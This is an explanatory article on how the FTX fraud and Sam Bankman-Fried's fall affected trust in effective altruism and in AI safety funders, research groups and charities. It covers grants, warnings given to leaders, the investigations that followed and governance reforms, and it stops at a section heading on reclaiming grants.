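# How the FTX collapse affected trust in AI safety institutions

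## FTX, effective altruism and AI safety before November 2022

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers bought, sold and stored digital currencies. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, days after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the company could not pay them. Over a million people could not get their money out. A jury convicted the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in 2023.

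Bankman-Fried was also the best-known donor of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Through EA he had become a funder of AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. He had also put about $500 million into Anthropic, a young AI company with a declared focus on safety. His fall therefore threatened the budgets of the groups he funded and gave outsiders a reason to distrust AI safety institutions in general, including research groups, evaluators (who test AI models for dangerous abilities), funders, policy groups and safety-focused companies. How good a reason it was depends on how close the ties had been, the oldest of which went back ten years.

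### How effective altruism came to AI safety

Effective altruism began as a way of thinking about charity. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the movement, and others in it compared how much good charities do with a given sum and concluded that the differences are very large. On that view, a person can do a lot of good simply by having more to give. This led to the idea of "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the pay. Kahn (2022) explained in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that the movement's members thought well-spent donations could do more good than anything the same person would achieve directly as a teacher or a doctor.

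MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, later pushed the movement towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that there will probably be far more of them if humanity survives. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so they conclude that even a small reduction in its probability may do more good than any other use of a donor's money. Kahn listed the dangers that longtermists emphasized: pandemics, bioweapons, nuclear war, asteroids, and powerful AI whose aims do not match humanity's. Many members of the movement also expected AI to help solve the other problems.

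Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades can worry about it without accepting any premise about people not yet born. Kahn noted that some researchers at the leading laboratories shared only effective altruism's belief that AI would be enormously consequential. Other researchers rejected the whole AI safety agenda, and the dispute was already bitter before FTX collapsed. These critics worked in what Kahn called AI ethics, on harms from existing software such as racist or sexist output, and many of them thought that AI safety drew money and talent away from real problems to hypothetical ones.

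AI safety was a small field. The effective altruism movement had spent about $40 million on it in 2019. By 2022, safety researchers worked at three companies that built advanced AI: OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, and Anthropic, which a group of former OpenAI staff had founded. Non-profits in the field included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and a few university groups worked on the same problems. Most of the philanthropic money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A smaller share came from Jaan Tallinn, who had made his fortune at Skype. The movement's own organisations included the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran its conferences and online forum, and 80,000 Hours, which advised people on careers that do good, including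 careers in AI safety. Both had the same legal parent, Effective Ventures.

### Bankman-Fried's path into the movement

MacAskill and Bankman-Fried first met over lunch in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Later retellings presented the lunch as a conversion. Sequoia Capital (2022), a venture capital firm that had invested in FTX, wrote that MacAskill laid out his idea like a business plan, in which $2,000 saves one life, $1 million saves 500 and $1 billion saves 500,000. In MacAskill's own, less dramatic account, given in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), Bankman-Fried came from a household of consequentialists (people who judge acts by their outcomes), cared mainly about animals in factory farms, and had already joined online discussions of career choice and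 earning to give. MacAskill was impressed that six months later Bankman-Fried had an internship at Jane Street, a trading firm, because many people agreed with the ideas but few acted on them.

Bankman-Fried took a job at Jane Street when he graduated in 2014. According to Fortune (2022), he claimed to have given about half his salary to animal welfare groups and organisations that promoted effective altruism. He then worked for a time at CEA, and by 2017 he had started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, where he recruited friends from the movement. Some soon left after a dispute over what they saw as his recklessness. He launched FTX in 2019.

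In an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained why he had decided to start FTX. Alameda was already profitable, and he gave the new exchange only a 20% chance of any success, which made him the most optimistic person at the company. But the largest exchanges earned a few billion dollars a year, and a 20% chance of earning even $2 billion has an expected value of $400 million. After discounting that figure further because FTX might succeed without becoming the biggest exchange, he still thought the plan was worth pursuing.

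Most founders would be more cautious than Bankman-Fried, because a second billion adds little to one person's life. He argued that for a donor, the second billion can do about as much good as the first. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed and gave the example of a bet that turns $10 billion into either $20 billion or nothing at equal odds. The expected result is 0.5 × $20 billion + 0.5 × $0 = $10 billion, the same as the sum at stake. Wiblin thought the bet was madness for an individual but "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view. Economists call this attitude risk neutrality. The conversation read very differently after November, but both men were talking about honest gambles with one's own money, which matters for how much blame the idea deserves.

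### What each side gained

The movement's main gain was money. 80,000 Hours recalled in an update on the movement's funding that there had been an earlier worry that no new donor had appeared on the scale of Good Ventures, the main partner of Open Philanthropy. By the time it interviewed Bankman-Fried, 80,000 Hours could introduce him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. He said that he had given away $50 million to $100 million so far and hoped to reach billions a year within five to ten years. He put the chance of eventually giving less than $1 billion at under 10% and suggested that anyone who doubted him check again in a year.

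Bankman-Fried also gave the movement a success story for earning to give, which had always faced the objection that people who get rich do not end up giving the money away. MacAskill shared that worry, and told Clearer Thinking that he contacted Bankman-Fried in early 2021 largely to find out whether wealth had changed his plans. Reassured, MacAskill went on to mention him on podcasts as an example of earning to give that had worked, someone who planned to give away 99% of his fortune. MacAskill denied that anyone set out to make Bankman-Fried the movement's spokesman. He said he was uneasy at first about a "crypto billionaire" in that role, but grew less so as the press coverage proved so flattering.

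Bankman-Fried, for his part, gained a reputation that was useful to his business, which needed the trust of customers, investors and regulators in an industry with a poor name. As a vegan who slept on a beanbag at the office and planned to give everything away, he was easier to trust than most of his competitors. Sequoia Capital, an investor in his company, retold the story of the MacAskill lunch, which suggests that it saw commercial value in the story. After the collapse, Bankman-Fried seemed to concede that such a reputation had value. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) quotes his remark to a Vox reporter about having had to be ethical: "It's what reputations are made of, to some extent."

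MacAskill thinks Bankman-Fried sincerely believed in effective altruism, because he took up its ideas at about twenty, before the movement was popular or had a name, and pretending for that long would have been an extraordinary con. That seems more likely than not. But his sincerity makes little difference to the movement's reputation, because fraud by a sincere believer is, if anything, worse publicity than fraud by an impostor.

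### The Future Fund

Most of the grants to AI safety came from the Future Fund, the longtermist grantmaking programme of Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation. When it launched in February 2022, the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It listed the safe development of AI first among its interests. Nick Beckstead, a longtime colleague of MacAskill's, ran the fund, and MacAskill was an unpaid, part-time adviser. The launch announcement named Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as donors. The last three later pleaded guilty over the fraud.

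The fund was designed to make grants quickly. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on projects they knew about. Staff checked each proposal for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications, and funded 4% of them. Staff made some grants directly. At the end of June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

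| Route | All grants and investments | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 (about $31 million) | 60 (about $11 million) |
| Open call | 69 (about $26 million) | 15 (about $5 million) |
| Chosen by staff | 25 (about $73 million) | 1 (about $4 million) |
| Total | 262 (about $132 million) | 76 (about $20 million) |

The staff figures for AI are calculated by subtraction, and all the sums are rounded. AI received more grants than any other area but only 15% of the money, less than biological risk ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). The largest AI grant on record was $5 million to Ought to build a research assistant called Elicit, and Lionel Levine's group at Cornell University received $1.5 million for theoretical work. Small grants were far more common, such as the $37,500 that supported one person's safety research, or the $3,000 to $20,000 that more than twenty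 students received for a summer's study. These small grants left a large number of individuals, many at the start of their careers, with a personal link to FTX.

The money also stayed mostly among people already involved in effective altruism or the fund's chosen fields. The fund had hoped its open call would attract company founders from outside, and was disappointed that most of the applications that interested it came from insiders.

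A later estimate from the fund's grants database puts its AI safety spending between February and August 2022 at about $32 million, though some recipients may never have received the full amount. That was a large sum for half a year in a field of this size, but the funding was precarious. When asked in October whether he had set up an endowment, Bankman-Fried said it was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing", according to Inside Philanthropy.

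### The $530 million

A much larger figure, more than $530 million, soon circulated. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary of the New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022), reports that FTX and its associates had given or promised this money to over 70 AI-related organisations, and that $500 million of it had gone to Anthropic. The Times article's own summary line gave the correct total but misleadingly said that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had spent it to fight what they saw as the dangers of AI.

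That $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, and it bought shares that the managers of the bankrupt FTX eventually sold. Kahn reported that Bankman-Fried led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic in 2022, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) described the same stake when lawyers argued over whether the jury at Bankman-Fried's trial should hear about it. Not all of the money went to reducing the dangers of AI, since Anthropic was building powerful AI models as well as studying how to make them safe.

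Excluding the investment, roughly $30 million remains, about 6% of the total. That is an average of around $430,000 for each of some 70 organisations, and part of it was only promised. One company had a very large shareholder who turned out to be a criminal, while several dozen research groups had a generous but fairly new donor. Open Philanthropy remained the field's larger and steadier source of funds. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates how much AI safety depended on FTX.

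### How distrust could spread

Reputational contagion is the loss of trust in an organisation because of wrongdoing by another organisation to which it is tied by money, people, ideas or name. Money is the simplest tie. ARC had accepted $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, and ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) stated its view that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. Nobody accused ARC of wrongdoing, but it had to decide publicly what to do with money it now believed should go back to the victims of a fraud.

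People can extend their distrust to institutions that Bankman-Fried never funded. Google owned DeepMind, which did not need his money, but Kahn listed it among the laboratories where a fair number of researchers were effective altruists or shared the movement's view of AI. MacAskill is the clearest example of a personal tie to Bankman-Fried, though his own organisations belonged to effective altruism and not specifically to AI safety. He told Clearer Thinking that joining the Future Fund and appearing on its website probably did more than anything else he did to link the movement with Bankman-Fried.

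Distrust can also spread through shared ideas. In a single sentence of *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) went from the "crypto scandal" to the complaint that the same ideology was driving AI research and creating a race to build harmful systems. This kind of argument does not require grants or shared employees, but it does require some link between the fraud and the belief. The natural candidate is the expected-value reasoning described above, in which a huge possible benefit justifies a large risk. The longtermist case for AI safety has a similar structure, but this is weak grounds for criticism. Buying insurance against a catastrophe also rests on expected value, and gamblers' use of the same calculation does not discredit it.

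The last tie is a shared name. Its clearest victim worked outside AI safety. *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?* (van Zuylen-Wood, 2022) describes Rocky Schwartz, the director of Effective Altruism NYC, facing possible financial and reputational havoc that she had done nothing to cause. Within AI safety, the name at risk was that of the field. Gebru's headline put "AI Safety" in inverted commas, which affects every group that uses the term, especially the Center for AI Safety, which has it in its name. MacAskill had foreseen a version of this problem. When Bankman-Fried wanted to call everything the FTX Foundation, MacAskill objected that a charity should not share its name with a company, least of all a crypto company. His objection led to the name "Future Fund", though the fund's web address still began with "ftx".

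### How to tell whether FTX was the cause

An AI safety institution's tie to FTX shows only that distrust could have spread to it. Establishing that distrust did spread requires looking at when trust fell, among whom, and why.

Any fall in trust that FTX caused should begin after the second week of November 2022, and a fall already under way by that summer needs another explanation. Timing is better evidence of FTX's effect on trust in effective altruism than on trust in AI safety organisations, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, nineteen days after the bankruptcy. Public attention to AI, and argument about the people who warned of its dangers, grew enormously in the following months and would have done so without FTX.

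Comparing people who have heard of FTX with people who have not is more informative. Suppose trust in an organisation falls by 15 points in the first group and by 5 in the second. Whatever caused the 5-point fall probably affected both groups, so a reasonable first estimate of FTX's effect is the difference, 10 points. But people who have heard of FTX tend to follow the news, so they will also have heard more about other controversies of the period, which could explain part of the difference. A single survey taken after the collapse also cannot show a fall in trust, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

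A student who says she dropped a career in AI safety because of Bankman-Fried is good evidence that the collapse damaged trust, particularly if she was keen on the field in October 2022. A longstanding opponent who cites FTX is much weaker evidence, because the scandal may only have added an argument for a view they already held. Lost trust also differs from lost money, though either would make an organisation shrink. Kahn feared both a shortage of funds and a generation of talented students being put off the field. A research group that cut staff in 2023 may have been as trusted as before but unable to pay them.

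## The collapse and the response of effective altruist organisations, 2022 to 2024

When FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November 2022, more than $8 billion was missing. FTX's terms of service did not allow it to use customers' deposits, but prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had been spending them since 2019 on Alameda's trades, investments and political donations, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). Prosecutors also alleged that he had given some of the money to charity, so organisations that had accepted his grants in good faith had to wonder whether they had spent stolen money.

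A year after the bankruptcy of 11 November, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and on 28 March 2024 a federal court in Manhattan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, according to DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* (2024). The court also ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*.

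### The first statements

The team that ran the FTX Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their open letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded their work. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and warned grantees that the fund would probably fail to pay many of the grants it had promised.

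MacAskill, who had signed the letter as the fund's adviser, published his own statement the next day, *A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022). He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda. If so, he wrote, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He cited passages against "ends justify the means" reasoning from his own book, Toby Ord's book, an essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and CEA's guiding principles. He conceded that some of FTX's goodwill had come from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and that he had probably been wrong to treat the misuse of those ideas as a speculative worry.

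He quickly issued a statement that unequivocally condemned fraud, but he did not include what he had known about Bankman-Fried beforehand. Readers noticed the omission, and one asked in the comments what checks he had made before joining the Future Fund and whether he had known about a dispute at Alameda in 2018. He did not answer such questions at length in public until April 2024.

### Whether the ideas were to blame

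Critics traced the fraud to the way Bankman-Fried reasoned about risk. He argued for risk neutrality in gambles with his own fortune, but an expected-value calculation does not distinguish between one's own money and other people's. It treats a customer's loss as a cost that a large enough benefit to the world will outweigh. On this view, a movement that urges clever young people to get rich for the good of humanity, and teaches them to calculate in this way, should expect that one of them will eventually steal.

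Defenders had two replies. The first was that the calculation, done properly, weighs against fraud, because betting customers' deposits also risks every later donation and the reputation of every cause the donor supports. Bankman-Fried lost all of these. The second was that nobody should do the calculation, because the person tempted to steal is the one most likely to underestimate the chance of getting caught. MacAskill's statement relied on the second reply. He wrote that people who think they are the exception to the rule against fraud are fooling themselves.

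The texts MacAskill cited show that leading effective altruists had opposed this kind of reasoning before FTX collapsed, but not that their opposition had much effect. In the comments on the resignation letter, one reader argued that Bankman-Fried probably never thought he was breaking the movement's principles, which would make those principles dangerous even though they sound reasonable. A former Alameda employee wrote in the same thread that Bankman-Fried had disregarded legal safeguards and tended to think that ends justified means, but attributed this to his character. The employee also suspected that he had always cared more about power than about doing good, but said that nobody should give that suspicion much weight.

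In the comments on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), one reader asked why effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history when they had founded less than 0.1%, and perhaps only 0.01%, of the world's start-ups. If the list has ten frauds and every start-up was equally likely to commit one, the chance that effective altruists founded at least one of the ten companies is about 10 × 0.001 = 1% at the higher figure and 0.1% at the lower.

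The 10% is less damning than it looks, because it consists of a single case and a comparison chosen after the event can make almost any coincidence look remarkable. Start-ups in general are also the wrong comparison, since few of them hold billions of dollars of other people's money. Effective altruists were unusually likely to run one that did, because the movement's advice to earn to give had led them into finance and crypto. This explains much of the coincidence, but it also means that the advice played some part in it.

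Some effective altruists argued that FTX would not have existed without the movement's institutions. TIME's account of Alameda's beginnings supports this claim. Bankman-Fried's co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and nearly all the early staff had joined because they were effective altruists. The first money came from two of the movement's donors. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. People who knew the firm told TIME that raising close to that much elsewhere would have taken months and cost far more.

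Even if FTX would not have existed without effective altruism, that does not by itself make the movement guilty of the fraud. FTX would also not have existed without Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried learned to trade. But effective altruists cannot easily dismiss the argument, because they judge their own work by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If the movement could count Bankman-Fried's donations among the results of recruiting him, it also has to count his customers' losses of $8 billion, which is many times what he gave away. There is good evidence that the movement helped to create FTX, but much weaker evidence that its ideas caused the fraud.

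The defence that professional investors were also fooled is sound but limited. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York stated in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* that Bankman-Fried had defrauded FTX's investors of more than $1.7 billion. One of MacAskill's readers pointed out that any trader who had foreseen the collapse could have made a fortune from it, and thought it unfair to expect charities to do better than the market. Others replied that MacAskill and his colleagues had an advantage over the market because they knew Bankman-Fried and the people who had worked for him.

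Another reader had asked a friend, a junior crypto trader, what he thought of Bankman-Fried in August 2022. The friend answered that he came across as "a bit evil" and that there was barely any divide between the exchange and Alameda. The friend still kept money on FTX and lost most of his savings. A charity with the same suspicions might well have taken Bankman-Fried's money too.

In AI research, critics of AI safety such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru used the collapse in an older dispute, though their main objections did not depend on whether the field's money had been honestly earned. The collapse did give them a better reason to doubt the judgement of the people who distributed that money, and those doubts grew when it became known what some of these people had heard about Bankman-Fried.

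### What leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried

TIME published its investigation in March 2023, based on documents from the period and interviews with seven people. Within months of Alameda's launch, its managers could not tell how much money the firm had. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, said that the firm had no clear record of its trades and that Bankman-Fried treated all its money as a single pool. At a meeting in April 2018, Mac Aulay and three other executives offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain. He refused, and all four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

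Four people with knowledge of the conversations told TIME that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before that meeting and the months after it. Mac Aulay and the others had described him as dishonest and unethical in business, and had brought up his relationships with subordinates. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. In an email that TIME saw, one person complained that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

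These allegations directly concern AI safety's funders, since Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and Beckstead later ran the Future Fund. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not reply.

In 2018, CEA's trustees also considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and took no action, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022). Bankman-Fried was a trustee of CEA's American arm at the time and remained one until 2019.

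None of the people who raised concerns told TIME that they had warned of a specific crime or foreseen anything as large as the FTX fraud. They could hardly have done so, because prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019. Ben West, one of those who left Alameda before FTX existed, wrote in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that they could have had no first-hand knowledge of how the two companies later dealt with each other. Alameda's habit of keeping all its money in one pool was bad bookkeeping in 2018, when it was trading with its own and its lenders' money, and became catastrophic once the pool included customers' deposits.

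The people giving the warnings were not neutral either. Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics at CEA, and Bouscal, who told TIME that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side, had once dated Mac Aulay. Even so, half the company left, and a personality clash does not usually cause that many people to quit.

The warnings about Bankman-Fried were enough reason for leaders to stop vouching for him, but they were not enough to predict a fraud, and leaders do not deserve blame for failing to predict one. In 2022, while Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" He could have given a better answer without harming anyone by saying that Bankman-Fried was rich and generous but that many of his first colleagues had stopped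 trusting him. *The New Yorker* similarly wrote, in the subheading of *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, that leaders had no way to know FTX would collapse but "every incentive to ignore warnings".

The same magazine reported a later warning. In July 2022, someone told a private Slack group of the movement's leaders that a government body was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, and that his reputation was closely tied to effective altruism and might get much worse. A member of the group recalled "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill told the magazine that he did not remember seeing any such warning. In *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX*, AnonymousEAForumAccount (2024) treated the warning as one of the most important open questions and wrote that, two years later, no leader had said anything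 about it in public except to deny having seen it.

MacAskill gave his own account in two podcasts in the spring of 2024, and it differs from TIME's. He said he heard about the Alameda dispute only afterwards, while TIME's sources said people warned him in the weeks before the confrontation. He described complaints about bad management and excessive risk, but none about honesty. He recalled hearing of one relationship with a colleague, in 2022, and nothing to suggest that it was a problem.

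Where the two accounts conflict, TIME's is more likely to be right, because it had several sources and had seen emails from the period. People can remember conversations differently after six years without anyone lying, and these may have sounded more alarming to those giving the warnings than to the man receiving them.

AnonymousEAForumAccount also listed facts that the movement's organisations had been slow to volunteer. Around 2017 Bankman-Fried was one of the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours and had provided at least a tenth of the money it had raised in its first six years. Before founding Alameda he had spent about two months as CEA's director of development. None of this was improper, and disclosing it plainly in December 2022 would have done less damage than leaving outsiders to piece it together over the next year and a half.

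### Legal advice and silence

The organisations said little partly because Effective Ventures, their legal parent, began requiring staff and trustees in November 2022 to get central approval before commenting publicly on FTX. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the group's American charity in January 2023, explained in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that its lawyers had strongly and repeatedly advised silence. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers were looking for money to recover, and a careless remark by one person could have exposed every project in the group to a claim. Effective Ventures loosened the policy in February 2023, but staff still needed approval to discuss the group's relationship with FTX.

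MacAskill had a blog post ready by March 2023, but the law firm then investigating Effective Ventures objected that his statements could influence other witnesses. He recalled being told that the firm was close to considering resigning over the draft. He waited for the investigation and the legal settlement to finish, then for podcast hosts to find a date, and published in April 2024, seventeen months after the collapse.

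This was probably good legal advice. One reader of MacAskill's reflections, who had spent twenty years in a multinational company, thought it had also helped the movement's reputation, because admitting any mistakes would have associated effective altruism more closely with the crime. Another replied that a movement looks guiltier to outsiders the more it proclaims its innocence without evidence.

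Robinson's view is more useful because he had defended the policy of silence as an insider. He remained very unsure whether it had been a mistake, but he was clear that it had contributed to a loss of trust in prominent effective altruists and their institutions. People had joined the movement partly because its members debated everything openly, so they minded the silence more than supporters of an ordinary charity would have.

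### The Mintz investigation and calls for a public one

In December 2022 Effective Ventures commissioned an investigation from Mintz, an American law firm. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including trustees and project leaders, knew about the fraud. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (Robinson, 2023) announced this finding on 13 December, together with a settlement in which the charities repaid money to the FTX estate. Halperin (2023), writing for Mintz, confirmed the summary the next day and added that Ellison, Wang and Singh had testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew.

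That conclusion is convincing, because the three witnesses had already pleaded guilty and had strong reason to name others. But serious critics mainly wanted to know who had heard the warnings and what they did next, which the published summary did not address. Few had claimed that MacAskill or Beckstead knew of the fraud. Effective Ventures released no further details, saying that doing so could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal protections.

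Rebecca Kagan, a former trustee of Effective Ventures, called for an external investigation with public results. She had resigned in 2023 because she disagreed with how the board and the movement's leaders had acted before and after the collapse. She thought some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and shown no interest in reform after the fraud came out. AnonymousEAForumAccount supported her call in July 2024, but considered it very unlikely that any leader had known about the fraud or should have anticipated it. The proposed investigation was meant to explain the mistakes so that the whole movement could learn from them.

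Robinson argued against a further investigation, saying that journalists and the courts had already uncovered most of what anyone was likely to find. He thought the people who knew more had legal and reputational reasons not to cooperate, and would probably talk only if the investigator promised to keep the findings vague and anonymous, which would leave sceptics unconvinced. An investigator from inside the movement would lack credibility with outsiders, and he doubted that one from outside would understand the community well enough to convince its members. He also expected it to be expensive, since legal fees for the Mintz investigation and related work had come to more than $750,000.

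Anonymity is a real difficulty, but cost is a weak objection. The projects under Effective Ventures had combined budgets of over $100 million, so a second investigation at the same price would have taken less than 1% of one year's spending. Some of the open questions also do not need an investigator. For example, the members of the Slack group could each write a paragraph about whether they saw the July 2022 message and what they did about it.

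One of the sharper arguments for an inquiry came from a comment on MacAskill's reflections. Organisations in a scandal usually get rid of everyone who was close to it, guilty or not, which shows outsiders that they take it seriously. Effective altruists had declined to do this because it is unfair and has little to do with finding the truth. The commenter thought this gave them a stronger duty to find the truth another way. Most charities also have dozens of important donors who can insist on answers, whereas Effective Ventures had only one, Open Philanthropy, which was part of the movement. Many AI safety organisations depended on the same donor and were no more likely to face independent questions.

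### The regulator's findings

Effective Ventures reported the collapse to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, on 19 November 2022, and the Commission opened a statutory inquiry into the British charity a month later. In its announcement, *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*, the Commission stressed that it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees.

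The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), published on 22 May, was mostly favourable. It found that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's money, and it found no evidence that anyone had put FTX's interests ahead of the charity's. But two trustees had also held positions at the FTX Foundation and the Future Fund, and it was not always clear which organisation they were acting for. Until October 2022 the charity had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest. It had also failed to follow its own financial policies as its income grew. The Commission was satisfied that the trustees had since dealt with these weaknesses.

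The report was limited to how one British charity was run. It is good evidence that Effective Ventures handled the crisis competently, but it does not settle whether the movement's leaders should have trusted Bankman-Fried.

### Which reforms answered a known failure

Robinson admitted that many of the reforms at Effective Ventures would have been wise even without FTX. The table pairs the main reforms with the weaknesses that the collapse exposed.

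| Known failure | Change | Did it answer the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer boards ran both charities without a chief executive | Each charity hired a chief executive, in November 2022 and January 2023 | Yes |
| Projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid | Spending rules, minimum reserves and more experienced finance staff | Yes |
| Trustees with positions at FTX's charities had no clear rules on conflicts of interest | Trustees declare conflicts on joining, at each vote and once a year | Yes |
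| Leaders embraced a donor despite warnings about his character | Background checks on donors of more than $50,000, with more weight on character | In part |
| A claim over one project's donor could endanger all the others | Break-up into separate organisations | Yes for legal and financial risk, less for reputation |

The checks on donors deserve some scepticism, because the movement had promised them before. CEA announced a new policy on vetting donors after American prosecutors charged Ben Delo, a crypto entrepreneur and CEA donor, over weak controls against money laundering. CEA hired an outside firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year, according to Semafor. This was before the Future Fund existed. Robinson could not tell how much effort had gone into vetting donors before November 2022. The new threshold is $50,000, higher than the earlier $20,000.

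He also doubted that the new checks would have uncovered the fraud at FTX, since the screening service relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit. The more promising change is that Effective Ventures became more willing to refuse money because of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, and now keeps a list of people whose money it will not take. Such a rule might have made a difference in 2018, but it works only if the people applying it are willing to turn down a very large gift.

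Making whistleblowing easier, another of the reforms, does not address what went wrong with Bankman-Fried, because Mac Aulay and her colleagues had no trouble reaching the movement's leaders. The leaders heard their concerns and carried on as before.

The turnover on the boards is the least convincing change. By October 2024 every trustee who had served on either board at the time of the collapse had gone, including MacAskill and Beckstead. Robinson had told The Washington Post that the organisation had reformed its governance and replaced leaders on its board and staff, but the reasons he later gave for the departures were mixed. Some trustees had to stay out of all FTX-related business and so could do little of the work, and others were exhausted. One left after a case of sexual misconduct that had nothing to do with FTX. Kagan left because she thought there had been too little reform,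 so her departure is poor evidence of reform. Oliver Habryka, another critic within the movement, said that he had asked repeatedly and knew of no organisation that had dismissed a leader over FTX. The turnover does not show that anyone held the old trustees to account, though the new ones may well be better, and Effective Ventures now gives more weight to integrity and operational experience when choosing them.

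The break-up of Effective Ventures was the most far-reaching response and the one that mattered most to AI safety. In late 2022 the group had about a dozen projects, several of which worked on AI. Besides 80,000 Hours, these included the Centre for the Governance of AI, which did research, and BlueDot Impact, which ran courses on AI safety. All the projects belonged to the same pair of charities, so a ban on discussing FTX could apply to an AI policy researcher, and a claim from the FTX estate against one project's grant could threaten the whole group.

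In December 2023 Robinson announced that every project would become independent, which he expected to take one to two years. By October 2024 several had left, including the Centre for the Governance of AI. Separation protects each organisation from the others' lawsuits and debts. It protects them less from distrust, since someone who thinks worse of 80,000 Hours because of Bankman-Fried probably never knew which charity employed its staff.

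## Grants cancelled, returned and reclaimed, 2022 to 2025

After FTX went bankrupt, its Future Fund stopped paying grants it had promised, and people who had already received money learned they might have to return it, even if they had spent it. The fund had made hundreds of grants, so many people faced one of these problems, and some faced both.

### Projects left without money

At least 20 researchers at leading universities had won FTX grants of more than $100,000 each, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). University projects had received more than $13 million in total. After the collapse, some researchers never got the money they had been promised, while others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to. Some had to abandon their PhD programmes, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*,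 which summarises a news article.

These researchers worked in many fields, and the figures do not show how many of them studied AI safety. Grantees elsewhere had the same trouble. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* gives the example of the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, an Indian charity that had expected several years of support for teaching gifted children online. Its staff learned of the collapse from the EA Forum and heard nothing from the fund.

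The Future Fund had made many small grants to individuals, and someone living on a one-year research grant usually cannot absorb a missed payment the way an organisation with reserves can. The sudden stop therefore probably did more damage in AI safety than one would expect from the sums involved. This harm came from lost money, and nobody had reason to think worse of a student because her funder turned out to be a fraud.

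### How a bankruptcy estate reclaims a gift

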